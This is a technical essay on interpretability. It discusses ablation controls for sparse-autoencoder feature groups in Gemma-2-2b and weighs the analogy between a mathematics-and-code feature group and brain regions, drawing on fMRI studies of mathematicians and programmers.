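Among features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had at least eight usable contexts, and only 25 of those passed the test. Between 14% and 36% of the usable features, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Of 239 features active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, three passed. This makes sense because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different scores each time.

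The study compares each feature only with itself, so it doesn't test whether features with similar decoder vectors have similar effects. But it shows that similar vectors couldn't guarantee similar effects across contexts, because ablating the same feature has different effects in different contexts, even though it removes the same direction each time (a cosine of exactly 1).

Within a single context, small changes along nearly identical feature directions should have nearly identical effects, because the later layers act roughly like a linear map for small changes. This doesn't follow for features with only moderate cosine similarity, because a linear map can stretch the space unevenly and change the cosines.

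A direct test would ablate neighbouring features in the same contexts and compare the effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) has a suitable measure, although it uses images and compares a feature with its match in a second SAE. The measure sums the squared distance between the two effects over many images, then divides by the summed squared size of the first effect. If the second effect has the same direction as the first and half its size, the score is 0.25, which just passes the paper's test. Two perpendicular effects of equal size would score 2.

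### Random groups as a control

Hoang and colleagues also ablated groups of features and compared them with random groups, a comparison missing from the country experiments. For each of four tasks, they selected every feature that was active on at least 90% of the examples and met a similar condition for each family of prompts. This gave groups of 4 to 78 features. They ablated each group at the last position of the prompt, then did the same with 20 random groups of the same size with similar firing frequency and average strength.

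In one task, the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words and the model has to give the right label. Ablating nine features of one SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating the random groups left it at 93.6% on average. In another task, which uses invented categories, ablating 20 features cut accuracy to 17.9%, compared with 92.1% for the random groups. The smallest gap was in a copying task, where accuracy was 95.7% after ablating the selected group and 98.3% after ablating the random groups. Ablating the selected group lowered accuracy more in all 12 combinations of task and SAE.

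However, the match is imperfect because the selection took nearly every feature that is active on 90% of the examples, leaving few equally active features for the random groups. Some of the gap may exist because the selected features were active more reliably on the task. This problem is much worse for a group that fires mainly on code.

### An ablation test for the mathematics and code group

Nobody appears to have published an ablation of the mathematics and code group that Li and colleagues found. The obvious experiment is to ablate the group at layer 12, do the same with random groups, and measure how much worse each ablation makes the model at predicting mathematics, code and ordinary prose. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token.

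A careless version of this test would almost certainly find that the group is essential for code. Ablating a feature on a token where it doesn't fire changes nothing. Ablating any large set of features that fire mostly on code will therefore harm performance on code most and barely affect prose, even if the features have nothing in common except the documents they fire in.

The features in the random groups need to match the tested features in frequency and average strength within each type of text, not just in overall firing frequency. Suppose code makes up 10% of the text, and a feature that fires only on code is active on 0.1% of all tokens. It is then active on 1% of code tokens, while a feature with the same overall frequency that fires evenly on all text is active on only 0.1% of them. On code, ablating a group of these code features removes ten times as many firings as ablating an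 equally large group of features that fire evenly.

The losses in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice of control matters.

| 500 features ablated | Added loss on mathematics | Added loss on code | Added loss on prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the mathematics and code group | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Random, matched for overall frequency | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Random, matched within each type of text | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

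The group looks five times as important for code as expected by chance when compared with the overall match, but group membership makes almost no difference against the stricter match.

The example uses 500 features because the whole group is too big for a fair test. The two groups are roughly equal in size, so each has about 8,000 of the SAE's 16,384 features. The only set of that size that doesn't overlap with the group is the English group, so there would be only one control. Removing half of the SAE's features could also damage the model's output for reasons unrelated to subject. Deng and colleagues found in preliminary tests that ablating frequently firing features made the text incoherent, and Li and colleagues' groups contain both frequent and rare features.

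The closeness of a group's features affects how much an ablation removes. If ten features fire at strength 1 and have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1, their sum has a length of √10, or about 3.2. If every pair has a cosine of 0.5, the length is √(10 + 90 × 0.5), or about 7.4. Ablating a tight group can therefore do more damage than ablating a scattered one simply because it moves the activation further. Reporting the results with and without matching groups on this length would show how much of the damage it explains.

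Features that cancel each other also cause a problem when only one is ablated. Suppose two features fire at strength 10 with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their sum is (16, 0). Ablating the second leaves (8, 6), so the second entry rises from 0 to 6. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such cancellation explains some of the largest single-feature effects. In GPT-2, ablating one feature can raise perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 17%. Yet on average 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in an SAE trained with another seed.

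Gemma-2-2b is much less affected, with matches for 87% of its 50 most important features. But Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found pairs of opposing features in Gemma Scope, the source of Li and colleagues' SAE. An ablation test should remove both members of such a pair or leave both. Otherwise, removing a random group that happens to split a pair could do as much damage as removing the group under test.

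As with shuffles, the number of random groups limits how small a p-value the test can produce. With 20 groups, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.05. Adding more groups is practical because the runs need only the existing model and SAE, so they take far less compute than the retraining experiments that would identify the cause of the clusters.

Amplification avoids the main weakness of ablation because it can activate the features in prose, where they are normally inactive. If amplifying the group makes the model continue a story with code or equations, while random changes of the same magnitude only garble the story, the features influence what the model writes as well as responding to code. Ablating only the features that fire on both mathematics and code would then help show whether the two subjects depend on the same features or were merely grouped together.

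To test whether position matters, we would need a further experiment comparing a set of features that lie close together with a set that is scattered. Both sets would have to fire together equally often, on the same types of text and with the same strength. If ablating each set does equal damage after matching for the length of the vector removed, the model gains nothing measurable from having the features close together.

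## Judging the comparison with regions of the brain

The abstract that Li and colleagues published in October 2024 describes the mathematics and code features as a lobe "akin to functional lobes seen in neural fMRI images". Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nerve cells. The 2025 journal version keeps the abstract's sentence, but its introduction adds that such "playful analogies are not meant to be precise" and only point to concepts and methods from other fields. It also concludes that the lobes are real and not a statistical fluke. The statistics support this only in the sense that the groups are not scattered at random, and they don't test whether the groups resemble anything in a brain.

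Li and colleagues explain the comparison by noting that brain cells with similar functions usually lie together, as in Broca's area (speech production), the auditory cortex (sound) and the amygdala (emotion). These are functional regions, which neuroscientists identify by what they do, rather than lobes. Anatomists divide the surface of each hemisphere into frontal, parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, mostly along large folds, and every lobe contains many areas with different functions. Broca's area is a small part of the frontal lobe, while the temporal lobe contains the auditory cortex and, deep inside, the amygdala.

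The clustering doesn't use the features' positions, so a group would count as a "lobe" in the paper even if its features pointed in every direction. There are also only two groups, so each makes up a much larger share of the SAE than any of the three brain areas does of the brain.

Several kinds of evidence help establish that part of the brain is a functional region. It responds more to its own subject than to other tasks that are just as demanding. It occupies a connected patch of tissue, in roughly the same place in different people. Damage to it impairs the function in question. Placing related cells close together also saves space and energy, because their connections can be shorter. Few regions meet all of these conditions perfectly, but together the conditions give "region" a definite meaning.

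### Mathematics in the scanner

Neuroscientists have scanned people working on each of the two subjects in Li and colleagues' group. For mathematics, *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) compared 15 professional mathematicians with 15 non-mathematicians of equal academic standing. Participants heard statements, thought about each one for four seconds and classified it as true, false or meaningless. The mathematical statements came from analysis, algebra, topology and geometry, and included one about measures on compact groups. The others were about nature and history, such as the treatment of debtors in ancient Greece.

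In both hemispheres of the mathematicians' brains, mathematical statements activated areas around the intraparietal sulcus (a fold in the parietal lobe), in the lower temporal lobe and in the prefrontal cortex. Statements from all four branches of mathematics activated these areas, with only small differences for geometry. General-knowledge statements activated other areas, including some near the front of the temporal lobe. The areas activated by mathematics hardly overlapped with those used to understand sentences, even though the statements were spoken sentences.

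Some of the mathematical areas belong to the multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions that become more active in many kinds of difficult task. Amalric and Dehaene therefore checked whether difficulty explained the activity. The mathematicians were about equally accurate on both kinds of statement, at 63% and 65%. The researchers also compared the mathematical statements each mathematician found easy with the general-knowledge statements the same person found difficult, and the same areas were still more active for mathematics.

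Simple arithmetic and seeing numerals activated the parietal and temporal areas used in advanced mathematics, in both mathematicians and non-mathematicians. Amalric and Dehaene conclude that advanced mathematics builds on older circuits for number and space.

### Code in the scanner

Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, scanned 24 adults as they read programs in Python and 19 as they read programs in ScratchJr, a graphical language for children. The participants had to predict what each program would do. In other trials, they read the same problems in English sentences. Both versions require the same reasoning, so any extra brain activity for the code version should come from reading code.

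Two further tasks located the systems of interest in each participant's brain. The researchers found the multiple-demand system by comparing brain activity during hard and easy tests of memory for the positions of squares, and the language system by comparing activity while participants read sentences and made-up words. Such tasks, called localizers, are necessary because the exact position of a system varies from person to person.

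The multiple-demand system responded more strongly to code than to the matching sentences in both hemispheres. Of its 20 regions, 17 showed this stronger response for Python and 14 for ScratchJr. The language system responded less to code than to the sentences, and its response to ScratchJr was not reliably higher than its response to made-up words.

No region specialised in code. Three regions in the left frontal lobe responded more to Python than to the hard memory task, but the difference between code and matching sentences was no larger there than in the rest of the system. Ivanova and colleagues therefore attribute the high response to the content of the problems. A search of the whole brain found no other candidates for specialisation, apart from visual areas that probably responded to ScratchJr's colourful pictures.

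A study published alongside this one, *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, used a different comparison task. It also found that understanding code activates a network of frontal and parietal areas that overlaps little with the language system.

### Is there a joint region for the two subjects?

In the imaging results, mathematics and code both activate frontal and parietal areas and make little use of the language system. This resembles in one respect Li and colleagues' two-group division of the SAE, which also separates mathematics and code from ordinary English.

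However, the active areas in these studies are separate patches across several lobes of both hemispheres, not a single region for mathematics and code. The multiple-demand system also responds when people remember where squares were, so its response to code is not evidence of a region specific to code. Neither study scanned the same people on both advanced mathematics and code. The closest comparison is between Python problems that involved arithmetic and those that involved manipulating text, and the multiple-demand system responded about equally to both.

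The boundary may also differ between the brain and the SAE. Amalric and Dehaene's participants heard mathematics in words, without written formulas, and their mathematical network still responded. The SAE group may respond mainly to notation, which would explain why scientific papers, which express much of their mathematics in prose, fall outside it in the three-group division.

Whether mathematics looks like a single unit in the brain depends on the comparison, because two kinds of mathematics can look alike when compared with history but differ when compared with each other. The review *Cortical circuits for mathematical knowledge* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2018) describes mathematics as a major subdivision of the brain's networks for meaning. But *Algebra dissociates from arithmetic in the brain semantic network* reports that, in 30 undergraduates, algebra activated the angular gyrus more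 than arithmetic did, while arithmetic activated the left insula and several other areas more. The same problem arises when counting clusters in an SAE, since Li and colleagues' English features form one group or two depending on the setting.

### Does the SAE group respond selectively?

Li and colleagues named their groups after types of document that differ in subject, vocabulary, punctuation and layout all at once. Ivanova and colleagues' design suggests a better test, in which Gemma-2-2b is given the same small algorithm as a Python program and as an English description.

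Suppose, using invented numbers, that 6% of the group's features fire on the Python version and 2% on ordinary prose. If 5% fire on the English description of the algorithm, the group responds mostly to the content. If only 2% do, it responds to the notation. These results would justify different names for the group.

As a counterpart to the hard memory task, the test also needs text that has many symbols and strict formatting but no programs or proofs, such as tables of sports results, chess notation and legal numbering. If this text activates the group of features as strongly as Python does, "mathematics and code" is too narrow a label, just as "code region" would be the wrong name for the multiple-demand system, which also responds to hard memory tasks.

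### Distance in tissue and angles between directions

Unlike two nerve cells a millimetre apart, two features in an SAE do not occupy separate places. A feature for Python loops and one for recipes both write to the same 2,304 entries of the residual stream, in different proportions, and their cosine similarity measures how similar those proportions are.

Brain imaging uses nearly the same measure. fMRI divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers can list the responses of all the voxels in an area during one task and correlate that list with the list for another task. The correlation is the cosine between the two lists after subtracting each list's average from its values.

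Suppose an area has four voxels, whose responses are (4, 2, 3, 1) to code and (3, 1, 4, 2) to equations. Subtracting each set's average of 2.5 gives (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5) and (0.5, −1.5, 1.5, −0.5). Their inner product is 3 and each has a squared length of 5, so the correlation is 3/5 = 0.6. If the first and last voxels swapped positions in the brain but kept their responses, different voxels would be neighbours but the correlation would still be 0.6. Similarly, reordering the 2,304 entries of every decoder vector in the same way leaves every cosine between the vectors unchanged.

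Ivanova and colleagues calculated such correlations within the language system. The pattern for Python problems correlated at 0.69 with the pattern for matching sentence problems and at 0.65 with the pattern for ordinary sentence reading. Python patterns from separate runs correlated at 0.73. The language system therefore responds partly to the content of a problem, but it doesn't follow that Python and sentence problems occupy neighbouring places, because both patterns cover the same tissue.

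Amalric and Dehaene used the same method in the parietal and temporal areas of their mathematical network. The patterns for the four branches of mathematics were more similar to each other than to the pattern for general knowledge. Of the findings in these studies, this is the most similar to Li and colleagues' result, because both concern similar directions in a shared space. It supports comparing related features to related activity patterns. This comparison is more accurate than the one with a lobe, but less striking, because it doesn't give the features or the patterns a separate location.

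A connected patch also means something different in a high-dimensional space. The cortex is a folded sheet, so a region on it has an edge and room for only a few neighbours. Decoder vectors can form separable groups even when the vectors in a group are hardly closer to each other than to those outside it, which has no good equivalent on a sheet.

### Damage and consistent location

Ablating a group of features is the equivalent of damaging a brain region, but nobody appears to have published an ablation of the mathematics and code group. Evidence that the group fires selectively can't replace one. Ivanova and colleagues note that damage to the left parietal cortex can impair people's ability to work with numbers, even though scans do not show this area responding selectively to number tasks. Likewise, how selectively a group of features fires on code may not show how much the group matters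 for code.

A consistent location is harder to define for features than for brain areas. People's brains share folds and other landmarks, so researchers can check whether activity falls in about the same place in each person. Two separately trained language models have no common axes, so researchers would have to fit a map from one space to the other, for example by running both models on the same text, before they could check whether the code features are in the same place. SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds do share axes, but researchers have compared their individual features, not the location of the code features as a group.

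The location of the brain's mathematical network seems to be set early, whereas an SAE has no such layout before training. Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues (2026), in *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network*, followed children from preschool into the first years of elementary school and recorded their brain responses to mathematical sentences. The network was already in place before the children started school, and schooling then refined it, increasing some responses and reducing others.

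### The cost of connections

The usual explanation for why related brain cells lie together is that the brain is under pressure to keep its connections short and removes many that it doesn't need (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025, *TopoNets*). Ivanova and colleagues were therefore surprised that the response to code extended across the whole multiple-demand system, since any cells that specialised in code should have been next to each other. They suggest that specialisation may take more years of practice, that fMRI may be too coarse to detect it, or that a system for solving new problems has to remain flexible.

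A language model has no connections whose length depends on the angle between two features. A later layer of Gemma-2-2b measures a direction in the residual stream by multiplying each of the 2,304 entries by a weight and adding up the results. This takes the same number of multiplications for every direction.

The angle can still affect how large the weights need to be. Let d₁ and d₂ be decoder vectors of length one with cosine c. The shortest weight vector w that gives an output of 1 for both features has the squared length

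‖w‖² = 2 / (1 + c)

which is 2 if the features are perpendicular and 1.33 if c is 0.5. If the layer instead has to give 1 for the first feature and −1 for the second, the formula becomes

‖w‖² = 2 / (1 − c)

and the squared length rises from 2 to 4. A training penalty on large weights therefore makes it cheaper to have two features close together if later layers treat them alike, and more expensive if later layers have to tell them apart.

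This is perhaps the closest thing a language model has to wiring cost. It would give code features a functional reason to lie close together, since many later computations might respond to all of them in the same way. But the strength of this pressure depends on what later layers do with the features, whereas a long connection in the brain takes more material and energy whatever it carries. There is also no direct evidence that this pressure shaped the feature cloud of Gemma-2-2b.

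### Models with a built-in layout

Researchers can give the units of an artificial network positions that are much more like positions in tissue. Deb and colleagues place the units of a layer on a two-dimensional grid and add a term to the training loss that makes neighbouring units similar. In their language models, they do this for the first layer of each feed-forward module, a part of the model that processes each token separately.

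Every input to such a layer has one weight for each unit, so its weights form an image on the grid. The method blurs this image by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. If Cᵢ is the image for input i and Cᵢ′ is the blurred version, the added loss is

L_topo = −(1/N) Σ cos(Cᵢ, Cᵢ′)

where N is the number of images. The total loss is

L_total = L_training + τ L_topo

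where τ sets how much the layout counts.

Suppose a strip of six units has weights (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) from one input, and blurring replaces each weight in a block of three with the block's average. The blurred strip is (0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33), and its cosine with the original is about 0.75. If the units are reordered so that the weights are (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), blurring changes nothing and the cosine is 1. Swapping two units along with all their connections never changes the network's output, but it can change this loss. A unit's position on the grid therefore matters, unlike in an ordinary network.

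In an image classifier trained this way, units that prefer faces, bodies or scenes form patches. The maps for faces and bodies match closely (structural similarity 0.79), while the maps for faces and scenes are opposed (−0.41). Deb and colleagues compare this to the visual cortex, where areas for faces and bodies lie near each other. In the language models, units in the same patch combine information over similar lengths of text. Deb and colleagues do not report whether mathematics and code form a patch.

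How much performance drops depends on τ. On a grammar benchmark, the smaller-scale language models scored about as well as an ordinary model, and those trained on more text came close. One image classifier lost 3% of its accuracy, compared with 6% for an earlier method with a similar layout, but the loss was 25% at the strongest setting.

Training rewards patches in these models, so finding them is not a discovery. The informative result is which functions end up next to each other, because the loss contains nothing about faces or bodies. The models do not directly test the wiring explanation, because the loss has no term for the length of a connection. It rewards smooth weights, an idea Deb and colleagues took from the way the brain prunes connections. They found that these models lose less performance than ordinary ones when small weights are removed, which fits the idea that a layout saves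 resources.

The table sets the four notions of closeness side by side.

| Measure | What it compares | Does it change if the units trade places? |
|---|---|---|
| Distance on the cortex | Two pieces of tissue | Yes |
| Correlation of voxel patterns | Responses of the same voxels to two tasks | No |
| Cosine of decoder vectors | Two features that write to the same 2,304 entries | No |
| Distance on a TopoNets grid | Two units of one layer | Yes |

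### Predicting brain scans from features

Other research connects SAE features to the brain directly by using them to predict fMRI responses. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) studies the same layer of the same model as Li and colleagues. It uses two SAEs. One also comes from Gemma Scope and has about 16,400 features. The other has about 32,000 and is a Matryoshka SAE, which is trained so that general features come first in the list and increasingly specific ones come later.

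The brain data came from eight people who each listened to 200 varied sentences three times in a high-resolution scanner. For every sentence s, Lepori and colleagues averaged each feature's strength over the tokens. They also calculated the sentence's surprisal, which measures how unexpected its words were to the language model. They then predicted the response of a voxel as

ŷ(s) = β₀ + β₁ × surprisal(s) + Σ γᵢ fᵢ(s)

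where fᵢ(s) is the average strength of feature i and γᵢ is its weight. A LASSO regression selected a small set of features, and a second regression estimated the weights. The researchers tested the predictions on sentences that they had left out of the fitting.

An average of 18 Matryoshka features per voxel predicted the voxel's response about as well as the model's full activation vectors. Surprisal was enough to predict voxels that respond to how difficult a sentence is, but predicting those that respond to abstract or concrete meaning also required the features. For example, a feature for scenery reduced the predicted response in 156 of 160 "abstract" voxels.

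The method also found voxels that respond to content about people. In the five participants who had more than three such voxels, 143 of 178 were in an area near the junction of the left temporal and parietal lobes that other studies have linked to thinking about other people's minds. Lepori and colleagues did not use location to choose these voxels. They present the link as suggestive because they did not run a separate task to locate that area in the participants.

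The study's formula predicts voxel responses from how strongly each feature fires, without using the decoder vectors. If someone replaced all the decoder vectors with random directions and left the encoder alone, the feature cloud would lose its structure, but every predicted response would stay exactly the same. A good match between features and voxels therefore supports a link between what they respond to, but doesn't support the comparison with brain regions, since the locations the study reports are in the brain rather than in the feature cloud.

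The same limit applies to any study that uses only feature strengths as predictors. Lepori and colleagues mention two parallel projects from 2026, one on how meaning is organised across the cortex and one using recordings from inside the skull. In 2025, another team predicted brain responses from a sparse decomposition of word vectors.

To connect the two kinds of position, one could add up the decoder vectors of each voxel's selected features, weighted by γᵢ, and check whether the sums for neighbouring voxels point in similar directions. The baseline would have to preserve the smoothness of brain maps, as a spin test does. A positive result would mean that the layout of the cortex partly follows the similarities between the model's features, but not that the model has a layout of its own.

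Lepori and colleagues took the features that best predicted one voxel in the language network and used them to predict other voxels. The average score was 0.51 for voxels in the same region and 0.50 for voxels in other regions. So regions of the language network respond to much the same features, even though some are in the frontal lobe and others in the temporal lobe. This complicates the brain side of the analogy, because although related functions often lie together in the brain, a single function can also extend over distant areas.

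### Where the analogy is useful

The best argument for the analogy is that it suggests methods and questions SAE researchers might otherwise overlook, such as localizers. Li and colleagues used the same collection of text to group the features and to name the groups. With a localizer, a researcher could instead define a code group from one contrast, such as Python against matching descriptions in English, then fix the group and measure its response to new programming languages, mathematical proofs and tables. Ivanova and colleagues did this with brain areas. Using both Python and ScratchJr kept them from mistaking a response to one language's appearance for a response to code.

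The analogy also raises the question of which scale to study. Li and colleagues leave this open for both SAEs and brains, and they think feature splitting makes the question more pressing. If one feature becomes several in a larger SAE, a single feature has no special status as the unit of analysis.

Lepori and colleagues found that their brain predictions relied far more on general features than on specific ones, although the general features (the first 128 in the Matryoshka SAE) make up only 0.4% of the total. They caution that this could partly reflect the scanner, because one voxel contains hundreds of thousands of nerve cells and may blur finer distinctions. The best scale for predicting a voxel may therefore be unsuitable for explaining how the model closes a bracket in a program.

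For a language model, researchers can test separately for each task whether a group of features is a useful unit of analysis. Suppose the individual strengths of 100 code features predict the model's probability of a closing bracket with an R² of 0.60, while their total strength alone gives 0.57. The total predicts almost as well as the individual strengths, so the group is a sensible unit for that task. If the total gave only 0.10, treating the features as a group would lose most of their predictive power. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the features point in similar directions, so a group can be a useful unit without resembling a region.
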